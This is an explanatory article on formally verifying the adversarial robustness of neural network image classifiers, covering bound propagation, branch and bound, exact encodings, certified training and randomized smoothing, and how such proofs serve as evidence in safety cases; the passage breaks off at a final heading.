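# Adversarial robustness verification of neural network classifiers and its use as evidence in safety cases

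## What is a robustness claim, and what is a safety case?

Adversarial robustness verification means trying to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer. The network is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "stop sign" or "give way sign". Trained classifiers can fail on inputs that a person can hardly tell apart from ones the classifier handles well, and such failures could be dangerous in a car or a hospital. Before a classifier goes into service there, somebody has to argue that the system is safe enough. A safety case sets out that argument and the evidence for it, which may include a robustness proof.

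### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of n numbers, and returns one score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score, written argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x). For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness values of each pixel, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers fit a collection of labelled examples, without anyone specifying what a stop sign looks like. This makes "correct" hard to define. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a proof of correctness needs a mathematical statement of what correct means, and that it is enormously difficult to write one for when a picture shows a dog. Robustness can be stated mathematically without defining what a dog is.

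The problem dates from 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, found by maximising the network's error, could make the network misclassify it. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on different data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) provided what became the standard illustration, using the image classifier GoogLeNet. Its three pictures, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), are a clean photograph of a panda, a faint pattern, and the sum of the two, which the network classifies as a gibbon. The pattern shifted each value by 0.007 on the network's input scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. An adversarial example is an input like the third picture, changed slightly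 and often on purpose so that the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such a small change can have a large effect, using a score that is simply a weighted total of the input values. If every value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With 3,072 values, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.031, the score rises by roughly 9.6. If the weights are all of similar size, random noise of the same size typically has an effect about 55 times smaller, because most of the changes cancel out. A classifier can therefore cope with ordinary camera noise and still fail when the change is designed to mislead it.

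### How small is small?

Any claim about small changes needs a measure of distance, and two are common. The l∞ distance ("l-infinity") between two images is the largest change in any single value. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For inputs with only two values, the points within l∞ distance ε of a given point fill a square, and those within l2 distance ε fill a circle.

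Work on colour images often uses an l∞ radius of ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to get a number between 0 and 1. The radius therefore lets each value move up to 8 steps in either direction. A green value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since brightness cannot drop below zero. All 3,072 values may change at once, independently. Counting only whole steps, that allows up to 17 possibilities per value and up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Testing cannot cover that many images, which is why there is interest in proof.

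The choice of distance measure affects which changes a robustness proof covers. Turning one black pixel of the 32-by-32 image pure green produces an image at distance 1 from the original in both l∞ and l2. Shifting every value by 8 steps produces an l∞ distance of only 0.031 but an l2 distance of about 1.74. A proof for l∞ radius 8/255 therefore covers the second change but not the first, even though the first is smaller in l2. Single-pixel changes can matter in practice. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green switches the classification from a red traffic light to a green one.

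### Local robustness as a formula

The basic claim, in the form that Kwiatkowska and Zhang give it, is short:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x′) = y

Here f is a particular network with fixed weights, so the claim does not carry over to a retrained version. The input x is a particular input, such as a photograph from a test set, and y is the expected answer. The inequality defines the perturbation region, the set of changed inputs that the claim covers. When the formula holds, the network is locally robust at x, but it may not be robust at other inputs. A global robustness property covers all inputs in a domain, usually with an exception near class boundaries, because the answer has to change somewhere.

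The same claim has a numerical form that is easier to work with. The margin at x′ is the score of the expected class minus the highest score of any other class:

margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over i ≠ y of fᵢ(x′)

The classifier's answer stays y as long as the margin is positive, so proving local robustness means showing that the smallest margin anywhere in the region is above zero. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) sets the problem up this way. For a two-class classifier whose margin is a weighted sum of the inputs, the proof can be done by hand. Within l∞ radius ε, the margin can fall by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that product is 9.6 and the margin at x is 12, the margin cannot fall below 2.4, which proves robustness. This shortcut doesn't work for a deep network, which passes its input through many nonlinear layers, so the proof is left to a program called a verifier.

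### An unchanged answer and a correct one

The formula does not specify where y comes from. If y is the network's own output at x, the claim is only that the output does not change. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the extreme case of a classifier that outputs "dog" for every input. This classifier is robust at every point and every radius, but it is useless. They conclude that robustness can support a claim about reliability only if y is the true label.

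Comparing the model's answers with the true label of x is not quite enough, because a changed image may have a different true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used a model that was proved, for 87% of the test images, to give the original image's correct label under every change up to l∞ distance 0.4. They then altered digits within that distance, aiming to make people read a different digit. The model agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered by their automated method and on 12% of those altered by hand. These results are consistent with the proof, which shows only that the model's label stays the same, not that the label is still correct for the altered image.

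Dong and colleagues rely on an observation that seems to point the other way. In the image datasets that earlier researchers measured, pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, where r is about three to seven times the usual radius in robustness studies. But that measurement covers only pictures already in a dataset, and Tramèr and colleagues made new ones in the gaps. They also used a very large radius of 0.4, or 102 of the 255 brightness steps. At a radius of 0.3, the share of hand-altered digits that people read differently fell from 88% to 26%. At 8 steps, the problem is probably slight for ordinary photographs. However, it is still an assumption that changes this small preserve a picture's true class, and no analysis of the network can confirm it.

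### What a verifier can establish

A verifier can return one of three results: the property holds, the property fails (ideally with an adversarial example), or unknown. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds. A sound but incomplete verifier's only error is failing to certify some robust inputs. Certificates from probabilistic methods are sound only with a set confidence, typically 99.9% according to Li and colleagues.

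Results for a whole test set usually take the form of certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that also have a certificate at the stated radius. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and a verifier proves 600 of those robust. Certified accuracy is then 60%, which is a lower bound on the true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust. If an attack, meaning a search for adversarial examples, succeeds on 200 of the 900, the upper bound is 70%. The other 100 images are undecided, since they were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked.

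Because of that asymmetry, a failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof. A successful attack disproves robustness at its input, but a failed one shows only that this method, with this much effort, found nothing. A correct proof covers every attack within its region, including those not yet invented. Early work shows how failed attacks can mislead. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on examples from their own fast, single-step attack, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that the attack was designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation, and that a variant with several smaller steps did better. According to *Adversarial Examples*, later researchers found that this kind of training could hide the slope that the attack follows without removing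 the weakness, and they devised an attack with an added random step to get past it.

### The safety case

A safety case, which comes from an older engineering tradition, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Dong and colleagues note that regulation requires safety cases in some industries, such as nuclear energy in the UK. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds medical devices and air-traffic control as fields whose standards and regulations call for them.

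Two notations dominate. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the first, GSN, a kind of diagram that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The second is Claims, Arguments, Evidence, or CAE, which Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, apply to an experimental autonomous vehicle. The correspondence between them is close, if not exact:

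| Role | GSN | CAE | Example: a road-sign classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement to establish | Goal | Claim | "It rarely enough takes a stop sign for a give way sign" |
| The reasoning that links statements | Strategy | Argument | Treat clean, dirty and badly lit signs separately |
| Outside support | Solution | Evidence | Test results; a verifier's output |
| The setting in which a statement applies | Context | A general-purpose "other" node | One country's roads, one type of camera |
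| A statement without support | Assumption | A claim without justification | "Sign designs will not change" |
| A reason to accept a step | Justification | Side claim | "These conditions cover all that matter" |

A top claim such as "the car is adequately safe" is too vague for any test or proof to support directly. Safety engineers therefore break it into narrower claims until each is precise enough to be supported by evidence. Drawing the argument as a diagram makes it easier to challenge but, as SCSC itself stresses, does not make it true. Assessors call a recorded doubt about a safety case a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes defeaters by which part of the argument they challenge. For the road-sign classifier, a bug in the verifier would undermine the evidence, while road data full of misread signs would rebut the claim directly. A subtler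 kind, the undercutting defeater, applies when the proof is correct but the claim still does not follow from it. Much of the difficulty with robustness proofs is of this kind.

### Reliability in use

The claim that a proof has to reach is usually one about use, and use involves probabilities. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, borrow the central notion from software engineering. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use; write Op(x) for its density at x. The chance that the classifier gets the next input wrong is then

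λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. Operational reliability is the probability of no wrong answer over a stated use. For N independent inputs it is (1 − λ)^N. An error rate of one in 10,000 sounds small, but over 10,000 inputs it leaves only a 37% chance of a clean run; at one in a million the chance is 99%. Independence is itself a strong assumption, since successive video frames of one muddy sign will tend to fail together.

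Ordinary test accuracy estimates 1 − λ only if the test images follow the operational profile. Zhao and colleagues observe that they often do not, because developers collect balanced data so that the network performs well in every class. For example, a classifier that errs on 1% of speed-limit signs and 10% of stop signs would have an error rate of 5.5% on a balanced test set of the two. The same classifier would have an error rate of 1.45% on a road where 95% of the signs are speed-limit signs and 5% are stop signs, and 9.55% if those proportions were reversed.

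### From proved points to reliable use

Suppose a developer has proved a classifier locally robust at several thousand test images and wants to write in a safety case that it is reliable in use. Dong and colleagues build an argument of this kind, which goes from local robustness to the reliability of the component, and then to the safety of the whole system. The inference has four steps, and each needs its own support because strong evidence for one step cannot make up for missing evidence for another.

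1. The proof is right. The verifier has to be sound in practice as well as on paper, and the network it analysed has to behave like the one that runs in the product.

2. The region is the relevant one. Bloomfield and colleagues object that the neighbourhoods in current use are arbitrary, and that an attacker can simply cover a stop sign. Rain, glare and a tilted camera may also take an image far outside an l∞ radius of 8/255.

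3. The points represent use. A local proof holds around its own input, and, as Bloomfield and colleagues also object, nobody can list all future inputs in advance. Some argument has to connect the images in the test set to the operational profile. On the strength of their objections to regions and points together, they judged in 2019 that such proofs could give only limited confidence.

4. The component's behaviour bears on the hazard. Paterson and colleagues insist that a safety claim differs from a claim about reliability or performance, since it depends on the system, its surroundings and the harm in question. Confusing a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph sign matters a great deal if the car acts on the camera alone, and much less if a map also supplies the limit. In the road-sign system they describe, an earlier stage first has to find the sign in the picture. If that stage misses a stop sign,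 the car may enter the junction at speed, however robust the classifier behind it.

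## How does a verifier prove that no small change can alter the answer?

A verifier can usually show that the smallest margin in the perturbation region is above zero without finding that minimum exactly. It only needs a positive lower bound, where a lower bound is a number that the margin never falls below. If a quick calculation gives a lower bound of 0.2, the answer cannot change anywhere in the region, even if the true minimum is 1.3. A lower bound of −0.4 is inconclusive, because the true minimum could still be positive. The verifier then needs either a tighter bound, which is closer to the true minimum, or an input whose margin is negative.

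For a classifier with ten classes, the verifier solves nine problems, one for each class that might overtake the expected one. In each, it minimises the expected class's score minus the other class's score. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) treats this subtraction as part of the network's last layer, so the verifier only has to minimise a single output at a time.

### A network small enough to check by hand

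Most verification research concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each neuron in such a network computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, z). The ReLU is active when z is positive, so that h = z, and inactive when z is negative, so that h = 0. If every ReLU kept the same state throughout the region, the whole network would reduce to a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the hand proof for a linear classifier would work. Verification is difficult because ReLUs can switch state from one input in the region to another.

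A network with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, is enough to show the main methods. The region is an l∞ region of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), and the network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

margin = 2.5 − h1 − h2

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use the same hidden layer, followed by further layers, as the running example in their overview. The margin is 2.5 at the centre and 0.5 at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). None of these inputs changes the answer, but a proof has to cover every input in the square.

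### Interval bounds

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation or IBP, pushes ranges through the network in place of single numbers. The sum x1 + x2 is smallest when both inputs are −1 and largest when both are 1, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The difference x1 − x2 lies in the same range. The ReLU turns negative values into zero, which leaves h1 and h2 each in [0, 2]. Taking the worst value of each gives

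margin ≥ 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5

This bound is inconclusive because of the method, not the network. h1 can reach 2 only when x2 = 1, and h2 only when x2 = −1, but interval arithmetic allows both at once because it doesn't track how each range depends on the inputs. In a deep network, the error builds up because each layer's ranges are computed from the overly wide ranges of the layer before.

### Linear relaxation

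A better method keeps the inputs in the formula for as long as possible. What stands in the way is the bend in the ReLU. Suppose a first calculation has shown that z lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always active and h = z. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and h = 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier encloses its bent graph in a triangle with three straight edges:

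h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper edge of the triangle joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Every pair (z, h) that the ReLU can produce lies in the triangle, so a bound that holds for the whole triangle also holds for the network. This linear relaxation is therefore sound, but it is incomplete because the triangle also contains pairs that the ReLU cannot produce.

A standard solver for linear programs, which minimise a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities, can minimise the margin over all the triangles together. Its bounds are fairly tight, but it is slow on large networks. The CROWN method, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), is faster. It uses one line above and one line below each unstable ReLU and works backwards from the output:

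1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with a line. Where its weight is negative, a larger h lowers the margin, so the upper line is the safe choice. Where its weight is positive, use a lower line h ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each z with the weighted sum that defines it, and collect terms.
4. Repeat until only the inputs remain.

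The result is a weighted sum of the inputs that never exceeds the margin. The shortcut for linear classifiers then gives the sum's minimum over an l∞ region. The 2018 paper provides similar lines for curved functions that some networks use instead of the ReLU, such as the sigmoid and tanh.

In the example both ReLUs are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is h ≤ 0.5z + 1. Both have a negative weight in the margin, which gives

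margin ≥ 2.5 − [0.5(x1 + x2) + 1] − [0.5(x1 − x2) + 1] = 0.5 − x1

The input x2 has cancelled out, which could not happen with interval bounds. The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 1, where it equals −0.5. This is better than −1.5 but still inconclusive. At the input (1, 0), for instance, both hidden values are 1, while the upper line allows 1.5 for each. These two excesses of 0.5 add up to the gap between the bound of −0.5 and the true margin of 0.5.

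With 3.5 in place of 2.5, the same steps give margin ≥ 1.5 − x1, which is never below 0.5. The relaxation alone now proves robustness, although interval bounds still fail because they give a lower bound of −0.5. The relaxation's bound is still one unit below the true minimum margin, but it is positive because that minimum is now greater than 1.

### Choosing the slopes

The lower line h ≥ αz is valid for every slope from 0 to 1, so the verifier may pick whichever slope gives the best bound. The example above never uses a lower line, but a small variant does. Add a third neuron h3 = ReLU(x1 + 1), which is always active because x1 + 1 is never negative, and let the margin be 1.5 + h1 + h2 − h3. This equals 0.5 + h1 + h2 − x1. If both unstable ReLUs get the same slope α, then

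margin ≥ 0.5 + α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) − x1 = 0.5 + (2α − 1)x1

The bound is −0.5 with a slope of 0 or 1, but a slope of ½ cancels x1 and raises the bound to 0.5, which proves that no small change can alter the answer.

A real network can have thousands of slopes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, tune them by gradient ascent, which makes small repeated adjustments like those used to train networks. This method is now called α-CROWN. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, though not always the best one, so the tuning can stop at any time.

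The tuned bounds can be tighter than those from a linear-programming solver, even though the solver finds the exact optimum over its triangles. The triangles' shapes depend on l and u, which are bounds that the verifier computed from earlier layers. The solver must treat l and u as fixed, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues explain that gradient steps can improve these earlier bounds at the same time as the final one, which shrinks the triangles.

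### Branch and bound

When no choice of lines is good enough, the verifier can divide the problem by picking an unstable ReLU and handling its two states separately. In one part, z is at least zero and h equals z exactly; in the other, z is negative and h is zero. Every input belongs to one of the two parts, so if the margin is positive in both, it is positive everywhere. If a part still has a negative bound, the verifier splits it again on another ReLU.

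For the original example, with margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, the search runs as follows:

| Part of the square | h1 | h2 | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 < 0 | 0 | Upper line | 1.5 − 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | Upper line | 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 | −0.5 | Split on h2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 < 0 | x1 + x2 | 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | Proved |
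| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 2.5 − 2x1 | 0.5 | Proved |

The three proved parts cover the square, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in it. The margin is exactly 0.5 at the input (1, 0), so no larger lower bound is possible.

Two ReLUs have four combinations of states, but the search needed only three parts because the relaxation was already good enough in one half of the square. A network with 100 unstable ReLUs has 2 to the power 100 combinations, about 10 to the power 30, so branch and bound can finish only if it settles most branches early, without splitting them further.

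The choice of which ReLU to split therefore greatly affects how long verification takes. One common rule estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the split with the highest estimate. A newer rule uses these estimates to shortlist a few splits, computes the actual bounds for each, and keeps the best. When Wang and colleagues tried both on a small classifier of colour images, the newer rule reduced the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the average time from 226 to 118 seconds. A verifier can also split the input region directly, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this suits networks with a handful of inputs rather than image classifiers with 3,072.

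### Exact encodings

Early complete verifiers encoded the network exactly as a set of constraints, added the condition that the margin is zero or less, and used an existing constraint solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. Any such input is an adversarial example, and if none exists, the property holds.

Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, allows some variables to take only whole-number values. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the standard encoding, in which each unstable ReLU gets a switch δ that is either 0 or 1:

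h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ uδ

h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

For h1 in the example, l = −2 and u = 2. Setting δ = 1 forces h1 to equal x1 + x2, and setting δ = 0 forces it to be zero, so the constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If δ could be any number between 0 and 1, the four inequalities would describe the triangle of the linear relaxation. A MILP solver typically starts from that relaxed problem and branches on the switches, so it too uses branch and bound. Its speed depends heavily on how tight l and u are. The tool MIPVerify starts with interval bounds, which take little compute, and solves linear programs to improve them only where tighter bounds can help.

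The other main encoding uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical conditions with arithmetic. A direct encoding treats each ReLU as either active or inactive, so with n ReLUs the solver may have to work through 2^n linear problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, to avoid most of that work. It stores each ReLU's input z and output h as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate h = max(0, z). It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs to the same pair.

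This delay reduced the number of splits needed. On networks with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype for avoiding aircraft collisions, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the state of all the rest. They also gave eight simple queries to general-purpose solvers, with four hours for each. The MILP solver Gurobi answered three, two of the four SMT solvers answered two each, and the other two SMT solvers answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one of them.

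### Why exact verification is hard

Every complete method described so far can take exponential time in the worst case, and better programming will probably not change this, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a short hint is enough to confirm a "yes" answer quickly. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

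Katz and colleagues stated the result for ReLU networks in 2017, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). They study whether some input in a given region leads to an output in a given set, such as the outputs that favour a wrong class.

The first half of the proof shows that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the violating input as the hint, without showing that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of ReLU states. Fixing those states makes the network linear, so a linear program can quickly find a violating input or show that none exists. The difficulty therefore comes from the ReLUs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time if their number is capped at a fixed value.

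The second half translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT problem consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. In the simplest version of the construction:

- Each logical variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true).
- Each clause becomes one ReLU. For the clause above it computes ReLU(xC − xA − xB), which is 1 when C is true and A and B are false, the only combination that breaks the clause. For every other combination of zeros and ones it is 0.
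- Each variable also gets a pair of ReLUs that together compute |x − ½|, which reaches its maximum of ½ only when x is exactly 0 or 1.

The output y adds up the |x − ½| terms and subtracts the clause terms. With n variables, y can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is broken. Deciding whether y ever reaches n/2 therefore means solving the 3SAT problem. The input region is an l∞ region of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½, and n/2 − y acts as a margin, so the hardness applies to ordinary robustness questions and to networks with a single hidden layer. Sälzer and Lange also show that it persists when every weight and constant is either zero, one fixed negative number or one fixed positive number.

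The result concerns the hardest cases, and an engineer's particular network may be easier to verify. Still, we shouldn't expect any verifier to be fast, sound and complete on every network.

### What "unknown" and a timeout mean

An incomplete verifier returns "unknown" when its lower bound is not positive. In practice, a complete verifier runs under a time limit and returns a timeout if it does not finish. Neither result is evidence that the classifier is fragile. Linear relaxation alone returns "unknown" for the example with margin 2.5 − h1 − h2, although that example is robust with 0.5 to spare. Scoring in the field's annual competition reflects this. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

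When a relaxation fails to prove robustness, the input where its minimum occurs suggests where to look for a counterexample. But Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a counterexample from a simplified model may not exist in the real system. In the example, the relaxed minimum of −0.5 occurs at (1, 0), among other inputs. Running the network there gives a margin of 0.5, so this is a false alarm, and the verifier has to refine its model and try again. A claimed violation can be checked by running the network on one input, but a claimed proof has no comparably simple check because it rests on the whole calculation.

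The number of undecided inputs also depends on the verifier and the time allowed. Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 100 robustness questions about one small image classifier, allowing one hour per question. Their own verifier timed out on 3% of the questions, while an older one based on linear programming timed out on 36%. A safety case that reports undecided inputs should state the verifier and the time limit, since another verifier might settle many of them.

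Tools often start with the steps that need the least computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first attacks the network. If the attack fails, it computes CROWN bounds and then α-CROWN bounds. If these bounds are not enough for a proof, it returns "unknown".

### How α,β-CROWN combines the parts

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2026 competition, combines the same bounds with branch and bound. It computes backward linear bounds, tunes the slopes and intermediate bounds by gradient ascent, and splits ReLUs when the result is still inconclusive. The β refers to a method for making full use of the splits.

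The variant with margin 0.5 + h1 + h2 − x1 shows why that method is necessary. In the part of the square where h1 and h2 are both inactive, the margin is 0.5 − x1. CROWN minimises this over the whole square and gets −0.5, at x1 = 1. But x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both negative in this part, so their sum, 2x1, is negative too, and x1 cannot be 1. CROWN uses the splits to simplify the ReLUs but does not enforce the conditions the splits place on the inputs. No unstable ReLU remains to split, so the search cannot tighten the bound any further. Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with CROWN-style bounds alone is incomplete for this reason. Their verifier called a linear-programming solver whenever this happened.

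Wang and colleagues removed the need for that solver by putting the conditions back into the formula with multipliers, which they call β. In the stuck part, the new expression is

0.5 − x1 + β1(x1 + x2) + β2(x1 − x2)

where β1 and β2 are zero or positive. Both brackets are negative in this part, so the added terms can only lower the expression, and any lower bound on it is also a lower bound on the margin. With both multipliers at ½, the added terms come to x1 and the bound becomes 0.5. As with the slopes, every permitted choice is sound, so the verifier can tune the α and β values together and stop whenever the bound is positive.

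The multipliers also reveal contradictory splits. Suppose a part requires x1 + x2 ≥ 0 for one neuron and x1 + x2 + 0.5 < 0 for another. No input satisfies both. Adding the two conditions to the bound with the same multiplier β, each with the appropriate sign, raises the bound by 0.5β, which grows without limit as β increases. The verifier can therefore discard the part as empty. Wang and colleagues prove that, with these multipliers, the method is complete as well as sound.

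The bound calculations run quickly on a graphics processor (GPU) because, like running the network itself, they consist largely of matrix multiplications. The GPU can therefore handle many parts of the region at once, and Xu and colleagues used batches of 200 or 400. Linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel this way. On the small image classifier mentioned above, the older verifier explored about 1,000 branches per question in an average of 2,400 seconds, or less than one every two seconds. The β-CROWN verifier explored about 208,000 in 118 seconds, or nearly 1,800 per second.

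The extra branches can let a verifier prove robustness for many more images. On one network for handwritten digits, CROWN without branching verified 1% of 200 test images, while β-CROWN with branching verified 70.5%. Attacks put the upper limit for any verifier at 76.5%. A complete method is useful even if it has to stop early, because the lowest bound among the remaining parts is still a sound bound for the whole region.

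The current tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible combinations from the relaxed problem, and it can branch on functions other than the ReLU. For smaller networks, it can pass a MILP encoding to a solver, using the tight intermediate bounds from α-CROWN. Its developers describe these components in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

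The difficulty of a proof depends on the network as well as the verifier. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, makes it resist those attacks well. But De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers cannot prove strong robustness guarantees for the resulting networks in a reasonable time. The training improves the network's answers at the inputs the attack finds, but it does not make the verifier's bounds over the surrounding region tight.

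Certified training includes the bounds in the training process. In its basic form, the program computes interval bounds for the region around each training image, then adjusts the weights to raise the lower bound on the margin over that region, not just the margin at the image itself. Halving the hidden weights in the worked example illustrates the effect. Both h1 and h2 now lie in [0, 1], so interval bounds alone, the method that needs the least computation, prove a margin of at least 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5 without the two splits required before.

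The same change shows why making a network easier to verify can reduce its accuracy. The original margin varied between 0.5 and 2.5 over the square, while the new one varies only between 1.5 and 2.5. The network has become less sensitive to its inputs, including any differences that might have helped it tell classes apart. Training on interval bounds also penalises the network for combinations of hidden values that can never occur. De Palma reports that training on such bounds alone gives networks that are easy to verify but noticeably less accurate on unaltered inputs.

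One might expect tighter relaxations to make better training signals. In fact interval bounds, the loosest, have worked best, which De Palma attributes to their being relatively smooth and continuous as the weights change. The main improvement has come from mixing them with adversarial training. The method CC-IBP, for example, trains on a blend of two margins:

blended margin = (1 − w) × margin at the attacked input + w × interval lower bound

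Setting w = 0 gives pure adversarial training and w = 1 gives pure interval training. In the original worked example, the strongest attack reaches a margin of 0.5 and the interval bound is −1.5, so w = 0.25 gives a blended margin of 0. With a smaller w, training adapts the network less to the crude interval method, and the developer relies on branch and bound after training to complete the proofs. Such mixtures balance accuracy and provable robustness better than interval training alone.

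The best certifiably robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered inputs than adversarially trained ones. De Palma narrows but does not close this gap by training a certifiable network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The resulting network is more accurate than those produced by earlier certified training and far easier to certify than the adversarially trained network. A developer who chooses certified training therefore accepts more mistakes on unaltered inputs in order to prove that small changes won't alter the network's answers.

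## How are networks too large for exact proof certified?

Branch and bound works through a network's individual ReLUs, and a large image classifier can have millions of them. Randomized smoothing and Lipschitz certificates avoid that work. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and derives a radius from how often the answers agree, so it applies to any network. Lipschitz certificates use a limit on how fast the network's scores can change, and they give useful radii only for networks designed around that limit. Both methods normally measure l2 distance, whereas most exact proofs concern l∞ regions.

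### Randomized smoothing

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and use it to define a second classifier g. To every value of the input x they add independent random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give:

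g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is highest

Let p be the probability of that top class. If p is above ½, g gives the same answer at every input within l2 distance

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If f gives the same answer on 84% of noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so the radius is about σ. At 97.7% the radius is about 2σ, and at 50% it is zero.

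### Why the radius holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the share of copies that f puts in class A cannot change much.

The largest possible change occurs when f, among all classifiers that output A on a share p of the cloud around x, outputs A on the smallest possible share of the shifted cloud. The A region of this f lies as far back as possible on the side the cloud is moving away from, so its boundary with B is flat and at right angles to δ. For A's share of the original cloud to equal p, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.

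Moving the centre of the cloud towards this boundary by ‖δ‖, the l2 length of δ, reduces A's share to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

With the flat-boundary classifier, A's share stays above ½ until the centre of the noise reaches the boundary, at ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other f with the same p gives A at least as large a share, so the radius holds for all of them. It is also the largest radius that p alone can justify, because the flat-boundary classifier's prediction under noise changes just beyond it. With more than two classes, the formula still holds if we assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability goes to one rival class.

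### What 100,000 noisy copies can show

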